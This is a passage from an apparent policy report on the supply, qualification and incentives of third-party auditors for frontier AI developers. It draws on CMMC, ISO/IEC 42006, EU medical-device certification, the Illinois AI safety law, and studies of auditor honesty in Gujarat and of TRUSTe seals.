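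A memo accompanying the suspension told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity, according to Byte Back (2026). The Cyber AB replied that contractors could still get a certificate voluntarily, and that it would help them win work from larger contractors. The Cyber AB has an interest in saying so, and a voluntary certificate will attract fewer contractors than a compulsory one.

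The shortage of assessors and the cost of certification were two of several reasons for the suspension. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that third-party certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. In 2021, the department had estimated costs of $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment.

It is unclear how much of the burden came from the assessors. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of press reports, notes that companies responding to the department's request for comments often blamed software licences, specialised systems and documentation. They would have had to pay for much of this anyway, because the 110 requirements applied with or without an outside assessment. If these were the main costs, more assessors would have shortened the queue without making compliance affordable.

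The scheme was created because compliance was unreliable, but for now contractors are assessing themselves again, with some government-led checks. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt they are accurate.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its review, and that more than half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October. Hive Systems mentions a narrower restart of Phase II among the options. As of 30 October, the department had not approved any of them or set a new date.

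### Do trained auditors find more?

CMMC's figures show how many assessors the scheme produced, but not whether its training and examinations made them better at finding problems. Some evidence on that question comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which a private auditing company checked suppliers against codes of conduct on working conditions, and compared the number of violations in each report with the make-up of the team that wrote it.

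Teams reported fewer violations if they had less training, had less experience, were all male, or included someone who had audited the same factory before. Experience therefore seems to help in general, but familiarity with one client seems to hurt. A field with few auditors and few clients will struggle to get the experience without the familiarity. If only a handful of people can audit frontier developers, they will keep returning to the same companies.

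The company in the study did not assign auditors to factories at random, so it may have sent its best-trained people to the factories it expected to be worst. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot rule it out. The researchers could also count only the violations that auditors recorded, and a longer list is only indirect evidence of a better audit. Finally, factory auditors look for fairly well-defined faults, such as a locked fire exit. Training someone to recognise these is much easier than training them to recognise an inadequate test of an AI model, because specialists disagree about what makes a test adequate.

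The results still give schemes a reason to record who was on each audit team. With those records, a scheme can look into cases where one group of auditors consistently finds less than another at similar companies, which it couldn't do if it kept only the final certificates.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of an AI auditor

The most developed entry conditions for AI auditors are in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. Its clauses appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditor uses to examine applicants. The certification body must ensure that each auditor has at least:

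- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years and under a more experienced auditor's supervision.

The supervised audits can be of quality management or information security, so someone can meet all four conditions before seeing an audit of an AI management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard, adds some protection by requiring a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit before the certification body authorises them. The AI standard also lists witnessed AI audits among the ways to demonstrate knowledge, but only "where applicable".

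The requirements are stricter for team leaders, who must have gained their experience in audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have found such a supervisor when the standard setting these requirements came out in 2025. It therefore accepts participation in three information-security audits in place of participation in three AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, which appears to mean until the end of 2027.

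The exception borrows from an adjacent profession, but only until a set date. The end date makes it better than ordinary grandfathering, at least for people who apply later. But these clauses do not require leaders admitted under the exception to prove themselves later on AI audits, and by 2028 some of them will be the experienced supervisors on whom everyone else's qualification depends.

The standard also relies on pairing. Each auditor must be able to apply some knowledge of AI, but knowledge of algorithms and machine learning can be spread across the team. According to a note, one person may not have all the necessary skills. Reviewers of audit reports must meet the same entry conditions as the auditors, so somebody qualified should notice if a team has accepted a weak explanation from Tarn. The person who signs off the certificate can have more general knowledge, provided someone else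 did the review.

Each certification body decides how deep each kind of knowledge must be, so requirements can still vary between them, as they could before the standard. One might ask candidates to explain how developers train a language model, while another might accept a certificate of attendance unless its accreditor objects.

These are reasonable minimums for checking how Tarn organises its work, but they are not designed for technical evaluations. The competence clauses mention risk assessment, impact assessment, data quality and bias, but they do not require auditors to show they can tell whether Tarn's tests would have caught a dangerous capability. A year of work related to AI systems would rarely teach anyone to do that.

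### Credentials that people can earn themselves

Individuals can also earn a qualification. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold an auditing qualification. Its multiple-choice examination covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing tools and techniques. Holders have shown that they can audit and that they know a fair amount about AI, but they have not had to audit an AI system under observation.

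Other credentials cover parts of the job. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions a certificate in AI governance from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and training in cybersecurity, data science, software engineering and internal audit. The roadmap uses "assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, which includes auditing. The government found that the quality of existing certifications was hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them.

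Research for the British government with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train AI auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use to auditors. An auditor with no AI credentials may therefore be more capable than one with three. In-house training can be excellent, but a hospital buying an audit has no way to compare what two firms taught their staff.

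The same research found that auditors need to understand an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that the necessary skills vary by role. Governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, and model testers need deeper technical knowledge. A single examination for all AI auditors would therefore probably test the wrong skills for each role.

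### Britain's choice between people, processes and firms

The roadmap considers three models for improving quality. Professionalisation means certifying or registering people who can show they have the right skills. Process certification means giving a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's procedure for auditing bias. Accreditation means assessing the firms themselves.

The government favoured professionalisation in the near term. It thought process certification could be slow and costly, and might make it look as if experts agreed on methods when they did not. Certification would also make it harder for a firm to change its method when a better one appeared. Accreditation was difficult because firms offered such different services and there were few standards to assess them against. However, UKAS was running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify AI management systems.

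Starting with people makes sense because they can keep their qualifications when they change firms or methods, so the qualifications lose less value when the technology changes. But a qualified auditor still works for an employer. If the firm allows two days for a job that needs two weeks, the auditor's certificate won't make up for the missing time. Registration helps only if the auditor risks losing it by signing off on the rushed audit.

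The government said it would first convene a consortium of professional and standards bodies, whose first-year work would include a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also help to write a skills framework and map the information that auditors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. This order is sensible because examiners need to know which skills matter before they write the questions. CMMC trained its first assessors before the department had settled the scheme, and had to requalify them.

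### Agreement on the subjects but not the level

The consortium will need to settle disagreements that the Ada Lovelace Institute found among people already in the field. The institute and CDT interviewed 15 professionals and experts in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards and training. They agreed that an assurance professional should know the technology, the law and risk management, but disagreed about how much of each a person needs and how to apply it in practice.

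Three syllabus headings are easy to agree on, but an examiner also needs to know whether a candidate should be able to rerun Tarn's safety tests or just read the results. The interviewees' agreement does not settle that, which leaves a significant gap.

The interviewees also disagreed about who should certify or accredit auditors. Some warned that certification might not make auditors' methods consistent enough to improve their work. Some welcomed standards as a way to clarify an audit's scope, while others had found that standards limited what they could examine. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each view is, and the interviewees had a professional interest in how the field develops.

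The institute recommends certifying people in modules, first in general skills and then in a specialism. An auditor of hospital software would not have to learn how banks detect fraud. A scheme could also launch with the modules it can already test and add others later. But candidates and employers may settle for the early modules, which will tend to cover paperwork because it is easiest to examine.

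*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to organisations by proposing tiered accreditation for auditors of frontier developers. A firm that is good at security audits could start by checking who can copy Tarn's model, while only firms that had demonstrated skill in assessing dangerous capabilities could make judgments about them. The paper's AI Assurance Levels are a separate scale that grades how much confidence an audit can support.

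Tiered qualification would make better use of the people available than a single pass mark, which would have to be set low enough to admit the security firm or high enough to exclude it. But someone has to set the test for the top tier, and many of the people who know enough to do so probably work for the developers or for the few organisations that would take it.

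## When the duty to be audited arrives before the auditors

All of these ways to qualify auditors take time, and a law that makes audits compulsory from a fixed date often allows too little. Every company under the law needs an audit by the same day, but the supply of auditors grows slowly because each new audit body has to hire people, train them and win approval.

Suppose 1,000 firms need a certificate from 1 January, and 20 approved bodies can each do 25 audits a year, or 500 in total. The last firm would wait two years. If five more bodies opened at the start of the second year, the queue would clear only about ten weeks sooner.

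Advance notice can solve this by letting firms spread their audits over the years before the deadline, but only if the bodies already exist. If the law gives three years' notice and a new body needs two years and four months to win approval, the 20 bodies have eight months left. They can audit about 330 firms in that time, and the other 670 miss the deadline.

Incomplete files from firms can also lengthen the queue. If they make each audit take 50% longer, output falls to about 330 audits a year and the queue lasts three years. If the law requires a new audit every year, as in Illinois, 20 bodies can never catch up, because 1,000 audits fall due each year.

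Governments usually respond by postponing the deadline, as the Pentagon did for its contractors, or by making it easier to become an auditor. If they do neither, auditors come under pressure to hurry. The 20 bodies could clear the queue in one year by doing 50 audits each, but with the same staff they would have half the time for each audit. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a rushed audit and a careful one lead to the same certificate.

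### Europe's medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is probably the best-documented case. It replaced older directives, partly in response to the PIP breast-implant fraud, and set stricter rules for both manufacturers and the notified bodies that certify their devices. Devices already on sale needed new certificates, and the notified bodies had to apply for designation again.

The main older directive once had 80 notified bodies, according to AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*. In early 2020, a few months before the MDR was due to apply, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counted 55 under the old directives and only nine under the new regulation. The EU then postponed the start by a year, to 26 May 2021, because of the pandemic. *MDR/IVDR* (Mezher, 2021) reported the designation of the 20th body under the MDR that April, weeks before the new start date.

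Designation took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission's (2023) proposal to amend the MDR. National regulators, the Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where member states' representatives meet, set up a joint team that reads the application and audits the candidate on site. The candidate then writes a plan to correct the faults the team found. The national regulator reviews the plan and may send it back, and the other parties give their opinions before the designation takes effect.

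No body could receive a designation before November 2017, two and a half years before the original start date. A body that applied then and took the average time would have had about two months left to certify new devices, which usually takes more than a year per certificate. That average includes the pandemic, when on-site audits were the main hurdle, according to *MDR Notified Bodies*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. The first bodies were designated by spring 2019, but the timetable left little room for even ordinary delays. Eighteen months after the original start date, 29 applications were still in progress, and ten of those applicants had not even received a preliminary report, according to Bristows' *What's the wait?*.

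The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, shows how supply and demand developed. Team-NB's members have about four-fifths of the market.

| End of year | Designated notified bodies | Applications to Team-NB members, cumulative | Certificates from Team-NB members, cumulative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
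| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The number of designated bodies doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the number of certificates that association members issued each year grew almost sevenfold, from about 700 to 4,800. Some of that growth came from more bodies joining the association. Most of it probably reflects the long delay between a body's designation and its first certificates, and the experience its staff gained in between. The number of approved auditors is therefore a poor guide to how many audits they will finish in the following year.

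### Two extensions and some easier rules

Devices certified under the old directives could stay on sale until their certificates expired, or until 26 May 2024 at the latest. This only postponed the rush. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications for new certificates and issued 1,990. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. At their existing pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the deadline.

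The Commission proposed a second extension in January 2023, and the EU adopted it in March. Higher-risk devices now have until the end of 2027 and others until the end of 2028, provided the manufacturer has already taken steps to switch to the new rules. The Commission did not prepare a dedicated impact assessment because it considered the matter too urgent. A parallel regulation on diagnostic tests had already needed an extension in January 2022, and by mid-2024 regulators were asking for another.

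The forecast of 7,000 certificates was slightly low. Notified bodies had issued 6,978 by February 2024 and 8,900 by June, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Even so, many thousands of devices would have lost their right to be on the market without the extension.

The EU also relaxed some rules for the notified bodies. MDCG credits several changes with good results, including partly remote audits and a looser reading of which staff count as a body's own employees. Regulators also deferred full reassessments of the bodies. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports that the first would come five years after designation instead of three.

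Remote interviews are not necessarily worse than on-site ones. Deferring reassessment seems riskier because regulators would wait longer to recheck the newer bodies, which they knew least about. Of the 49 bodies designated by June 2024, 23 had been designated since the start of 2022.

There is little public evidence that notified bodies rushed their work. In February 2026, half of the bodies that had issued combined certificates for a product and its quality system said that a new one took 13 to 18 months, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months. These figures cover the whole period from contract to certificate, so they don't show how many hours an assessor spent on the file.

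By then the 52 bodies had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference doesn't show how many applications were still waiting, because some had been refused or withdrawn, 9,724 were requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates.

Postponement may also have reduced the supply of assessors. Team-NB's members issued about 4,300 certificates in 2025, fewer than the year before. They also cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, the first fall in staff for over ten years. This may be because manufacturers with a deadline in 2027 or 2028 were in less of a hurry to apply. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites the consultancy EY, which instead blamed the complexity of the rules and found that over half of the EU's device companies had cut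 their product ranges. If the later deadline was the main cause, notified bodies could be short of staff again just before it arrives.

### Who caused the delay?

Regulators mostly blamed the manufacturers. According to December 2021 figures cited by MDCG (2022), notified bodies had refused nearly 37% of applications as incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Has the MDCG found the answer to the slow rate of MDR certifications* (2022) put the figure at over 50% but also reported manufacturers' complaints that notified bodies were slow to respond and that interpretations of the rules varied between notified bodies, and even within one. Such variation would make it hard to know what a complete application was.

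Both percentages look wrong if they refer to all applications. Notified bodies had received 3,920 applications by September 2021, and 37% of those would be about 1,450 refusals. In October 2022 they reported only 232 refusals in total, according to the Austrian institute. The 37% may be the share of refusals that were due to incomplete applications. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* gives 39% for that share in 2025.

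The checks that notified bodies make when a file arrives are better evidence against the manufacturers. In 2021, 57% of the bodies in Team-NB's survey said that less than a quarter of files were complete on arrival. By 2025 only 23% said so, so manufacturers had improved. But in February 2026 only 14 of the 52 bodies told the Austrian institute that more than half of their files were complete. The bodies judged their own customers by their own idea of completeness, so the manufacturers' complaint about inconsistency may still be right.

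The Commission's survey, as IPN summarises it, also found that the manufacturer has the file for 58% of the certification time and the notified body has it for the other 42%. In an 18-month certification, the manufacturer would have the file for more than ten months, and hiring more assessors would not shorten that time.

The notified bodies complained that manufacturers applied late with incomplete documents, and that regulators published guidance late, so the bodies had to keep retraining their staff (Team-NB, 2023). The Commission also cited both a lack of capacity and unprepared manufacturers when it proposed the extension.

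They may all be right, but about different years. There were nine notified bodies in early 2020 and 20 in spring 2021, so even perfect applications would have had to wait. By May 2024 capacity had grown a lot, but Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* that some manufacturers had still not moved their products to the new rules.

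Some skills are also scarcer than the total number of notified bodies suggests. In June 2024, all 49 could assess a device's packaging, but only ten could assess pacemakers and similar implants, and only four implants that use radiation. In February 2026, the most common reason for refusing an application was that the device fell outside the body's scope (30% of the reasons given). Lack of resources accounted for about 6%.

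### The EU AI Act has already slipped

The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies, though for fewer products. As passed in 2024, it lets providers of most high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, check their own compliance. Some biometric systems need a notified body, particularly if the provider has not followed official standards. Whoever already assesses a regulated product generally assesses the AI in it too. General-purpose models like Tarn's come under a separate part of the Act that does not use notified bodies.

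The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

The extra time helps only if candidates apply early. A body that applied in August 2026 and waited as long as the average MDR applicant would receive its designation in November 2028, after both of the new dates. The AI Act has its own procedure, which may be quicker, but governments have good reason, given the MDR's record, not to count on it.

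### What Illinois requires

Illinois will not designate auditors under SB 315, its AI safety law. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must have an annual audit if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If Tarn grew past that threshold after the law took effect, it would have 90 days before the duty applied.

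The auditor examines whether Tarn complied with one section of the Act. That section requires Tarn to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that its model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe, among other things, how Tarn identifies dangerous capabilities, protects the model from theft and manages risks from using the model internally. Tarn must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model.

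An auditor could check much of this from documents and interviews. Records should show, for instance, whether Tarn ran the tests promised in its framework before it released a model. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Tarn writes that its model gives no real help to someone building a weapon, the auditor cannot tell whether that is misleading without judging Tarn's tests. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but deciding what was reasonable also takes technical knowledge. The law firm Cooley also expects these audits to involve judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work.

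The Act requires less expertise than this suggests. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any. The auditor must also have employed or contracted safety experts, but read literally, this condition covers only past hiring and doesn't require such an expert to work on Tarn's audit.

The independence rule is clearer. Apart from the fee, neither Tarn nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

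*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that no licence, registry or board backs these requirements. It was written by two founders of an AI assurance company, who have a commercial interest in the answer, but the text of the Act supports their point. The paper also argues that many AI evaluation labs could not serve as auditors because they have research relationships with developers. This seems too strong, since the Act bars financial interests, and a lab that has worked with Tarn without holding a stake in it might well qualify.

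Tarn must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who leaves without notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding.

The auditor's signed report must explain any material deviations from the Act's requirements. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kinds of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

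These reports could become the first public evidence of how good AI auditors are, since readers could compare who did each audit and how. How useful they are will depend on the redactions. Tarn may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security, which are likely to include the most informative parts of a safety test.

If Tarn does not get an audit, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered. The audit clause has no exception for a developer that can't find a competent auditor, so Tarn would have to choose between a weak auditor and the risk of a fine, and the weak auditor would probably look safer.

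Developers can reduce this problem by starting early. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give the auditor practice. But the industry may ask for easier requirements instead. Miller (2026) reports in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists plan to seek changes before the law takes effect.

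### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the AI industry. The vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

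The accord had four commitments but no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, after a meeting between its AI task force and the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company is to do:

- By 31 December 2026, hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
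- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The first deadline came four weeks after the announcement. That is enough time to sign a contract with a firm the company already knows, but not to develop a new auditor. The published commitments are voluntary, and they include no qualifications for the auditor and no date for finishing an audit.

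The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. This could be useful if the auditors point out standards that nobody could check. But if they also help write the standards, they would be judging their own work when they audit the companies.

### A short list of clients and a shorter list of experts

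The American and European dates now fall in this order:

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies hire external auditors under the White House accord |
| 1 January 2027 | The Illinois law takes effect, without the audit duty |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties start for most high-risk AI systems |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits start, and California's criteria for designating auditors fall due |
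| 2 August 2028 | EU duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| January 2029 | AI auditors in California must register |

Illinois developers therefore have to start hiring auditors just as California finishes deciding what makes a good one, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. A developer that wants to use a California-designated auditor for its first Illinois audit may not find one in time. The Illinois law doesn't say when in 2028 the first report is due, so a developer could wait some months for California, but that would leave less time for the audit.

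Congress could change this schedule. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would license the auditors whom developers must hire. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of these proposals is law, and the three that Transformer compares would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own only if the federal regime includes independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

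Unlike the MDR, the Illinois law covers only a handful of companies. If it covered ten, they would need ten audits a year. One body from the example at the start of this section, which can do 25 audits a year, could finish them in under five months. Even if a frontier audit took five times as much work, two or three such bodies would be enough.

The shortage in Illinois is therefore one of skill, like the shortage of European bodies that can assess implants that use radiation. But the EU limits each notified body to the kinds of device it has shown it can assess, so a manufacturer without a suitable body cannot get a certificate, and regulators can see the gap in their figures. Illinois has no such limits, so a firm that understands internal controls but not dangerous capabilities can accept Tarn's contract, finish on time and sign the report. The state would not see a queue of developers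 waiting for qualified auditors.

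## Who pays the auditor, and how rubber-stamping and certificate mills follow

Even an auditor who could find the faults in Tarn's safety tests may have a reason not to report them. Tarn chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The auditor could lose that contract by writing a critical report. A lenient report also takes less work, because an auditor who has already decided to pass Tarn doesn't need to rerun tests or chase missing records.

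### When a false pass pays

An auditor gains money from a false pass when

G > p × q × L

G is what the auditor gains by cheating, which is the profit from keeping the client plus the cost of the work it skipped. p is the chance that someone rechecks the audit, q is the chance that the recheck finds the fault, and L is what the auditor loses if caught. The chance of being caught is therefore pq, and the average loss from cheating is pqL.

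Suppose Tarn's auditor gains $50,000 by issuing a false pass, with $30,000 coming from the profit on keeping Tarn as a client and $20,000 from saved staff time. A recheck would find the fault half the time, and being caught would cost the firm $2 million in fines and lost business. The average cost of cheating is then $1 million times the chance of a recheck, so the auditor breaks even when that chance is 5%. Cheating is profitable on average if the scheme rechecks one audit in 50, which makes the average cost $20,000, but not if it rechecks one in ten, which raises the cost to $100,000.

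| Scheme | p | q | L | Average cost of a false pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New, with few rechecks and weak penalties | 1% | 0.2 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Break-even for a gain of $50,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Frequent rechecks | 20% | 0.5 | $2 million | $200,000 |

The first row is invented, but there are good reasons to expect new schemes to resemble it. Few people can recheck an audit in a new field, and most of them are busy doing audits. If they do recheck one, they may hesitate to call a judgment wrong when specialists disagree about the right answer. The auditor may have no licence to lose and few other clients who could leave. A scheme short of auditors will also be reluctant to expel one, because that would lengthen the queue for audits, and auditors can work this out.

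In some fields, accidents help expose lenient inspectors. If an inspector passes a bad boiler, it may well burst. The Illinois audits concern catastrophes that are rare even at careless developers, so many years could pass before an accident exposed a lenient auditor.

The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest when cheating would be profitable. It also assumes that leniency is deliberate, although people can talk themselves into believing a client they like. It is still useful because it predicts that the same auditors will behave differently if someone changes who pays them and how often their work is rechecked, and researchers have tested that prediction.

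### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Plants that could pollute heavily hire and pay an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator.

The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and its reports for other plants could become void. L was therefore large, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings, so p was close to zero.

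Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

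- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of an audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

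A 20% chance of a backcheck is a substantial threat to an auditor who invents several readings. If readings are selected independently, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance that at least one will be backchecked.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the pollution the colleges measured.

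Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of backchecks fell in that range. A reading just below the limit was convenient to invent because it passed the plant without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

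The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms signing up. At least in Gujarat, better incentives made the same firms report much more honestly, even though Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suspected that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

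Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. More honest audits cut pollution where an honest reading was likely to bring a penalty, so an honest report on Tarn would similarly need a regulator or customer to act on it.

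The main limitation is that the researchers tested the four parts as a package, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts probably depend on one another. For instance, central payment would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

The evidence that the accuracy payments helped is weaker. When they began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the timing of the payments was not random, so something else that season could have caused the rise.

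About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. The researchers adjusted for this and reached similar conclusions, though some estimates became less precise.

How far the results apply to AI is less clear. A college can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment, which makes q high. Someone could also rerun a test on Tarn's model, provided Tarn kept the same version. But rechecking the auditor's opinion that the test was hard enough would only produce a second opinion.

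### When the wrong companies apply

Certificates can also mislead because of who applies for them, a problem economists call adverse selection. A company that customers already trust gains little from a seal, while a dubious one may gain a lot. If the requirements are easy to meet, dubious companies may be overrepresented among certificate holders, even when the certifier applies its rules honestly.

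TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the lists of certified sites.

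| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a stricter competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By these figures, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Someone who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

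The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he adjusted for popularity and type of web address. He ran the first comparison because certified sites may have been more complicated and so had more ways to fail the tests.

One reason for caution is that Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Another is that SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. The data therefore show that the seal was a poor guide for users who took it to mean that a site was safe, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

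TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It replied that on average 12% of applicants were not certified, and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants, require the rest to rewrite their privacy policies, and still certify too many bad sites.

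TRUSTe's oversight of sites after it certified them was weak. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points to the business model, in which a certifier gets paid for each certificate it issues and earns nothing by rejecting an applicant.

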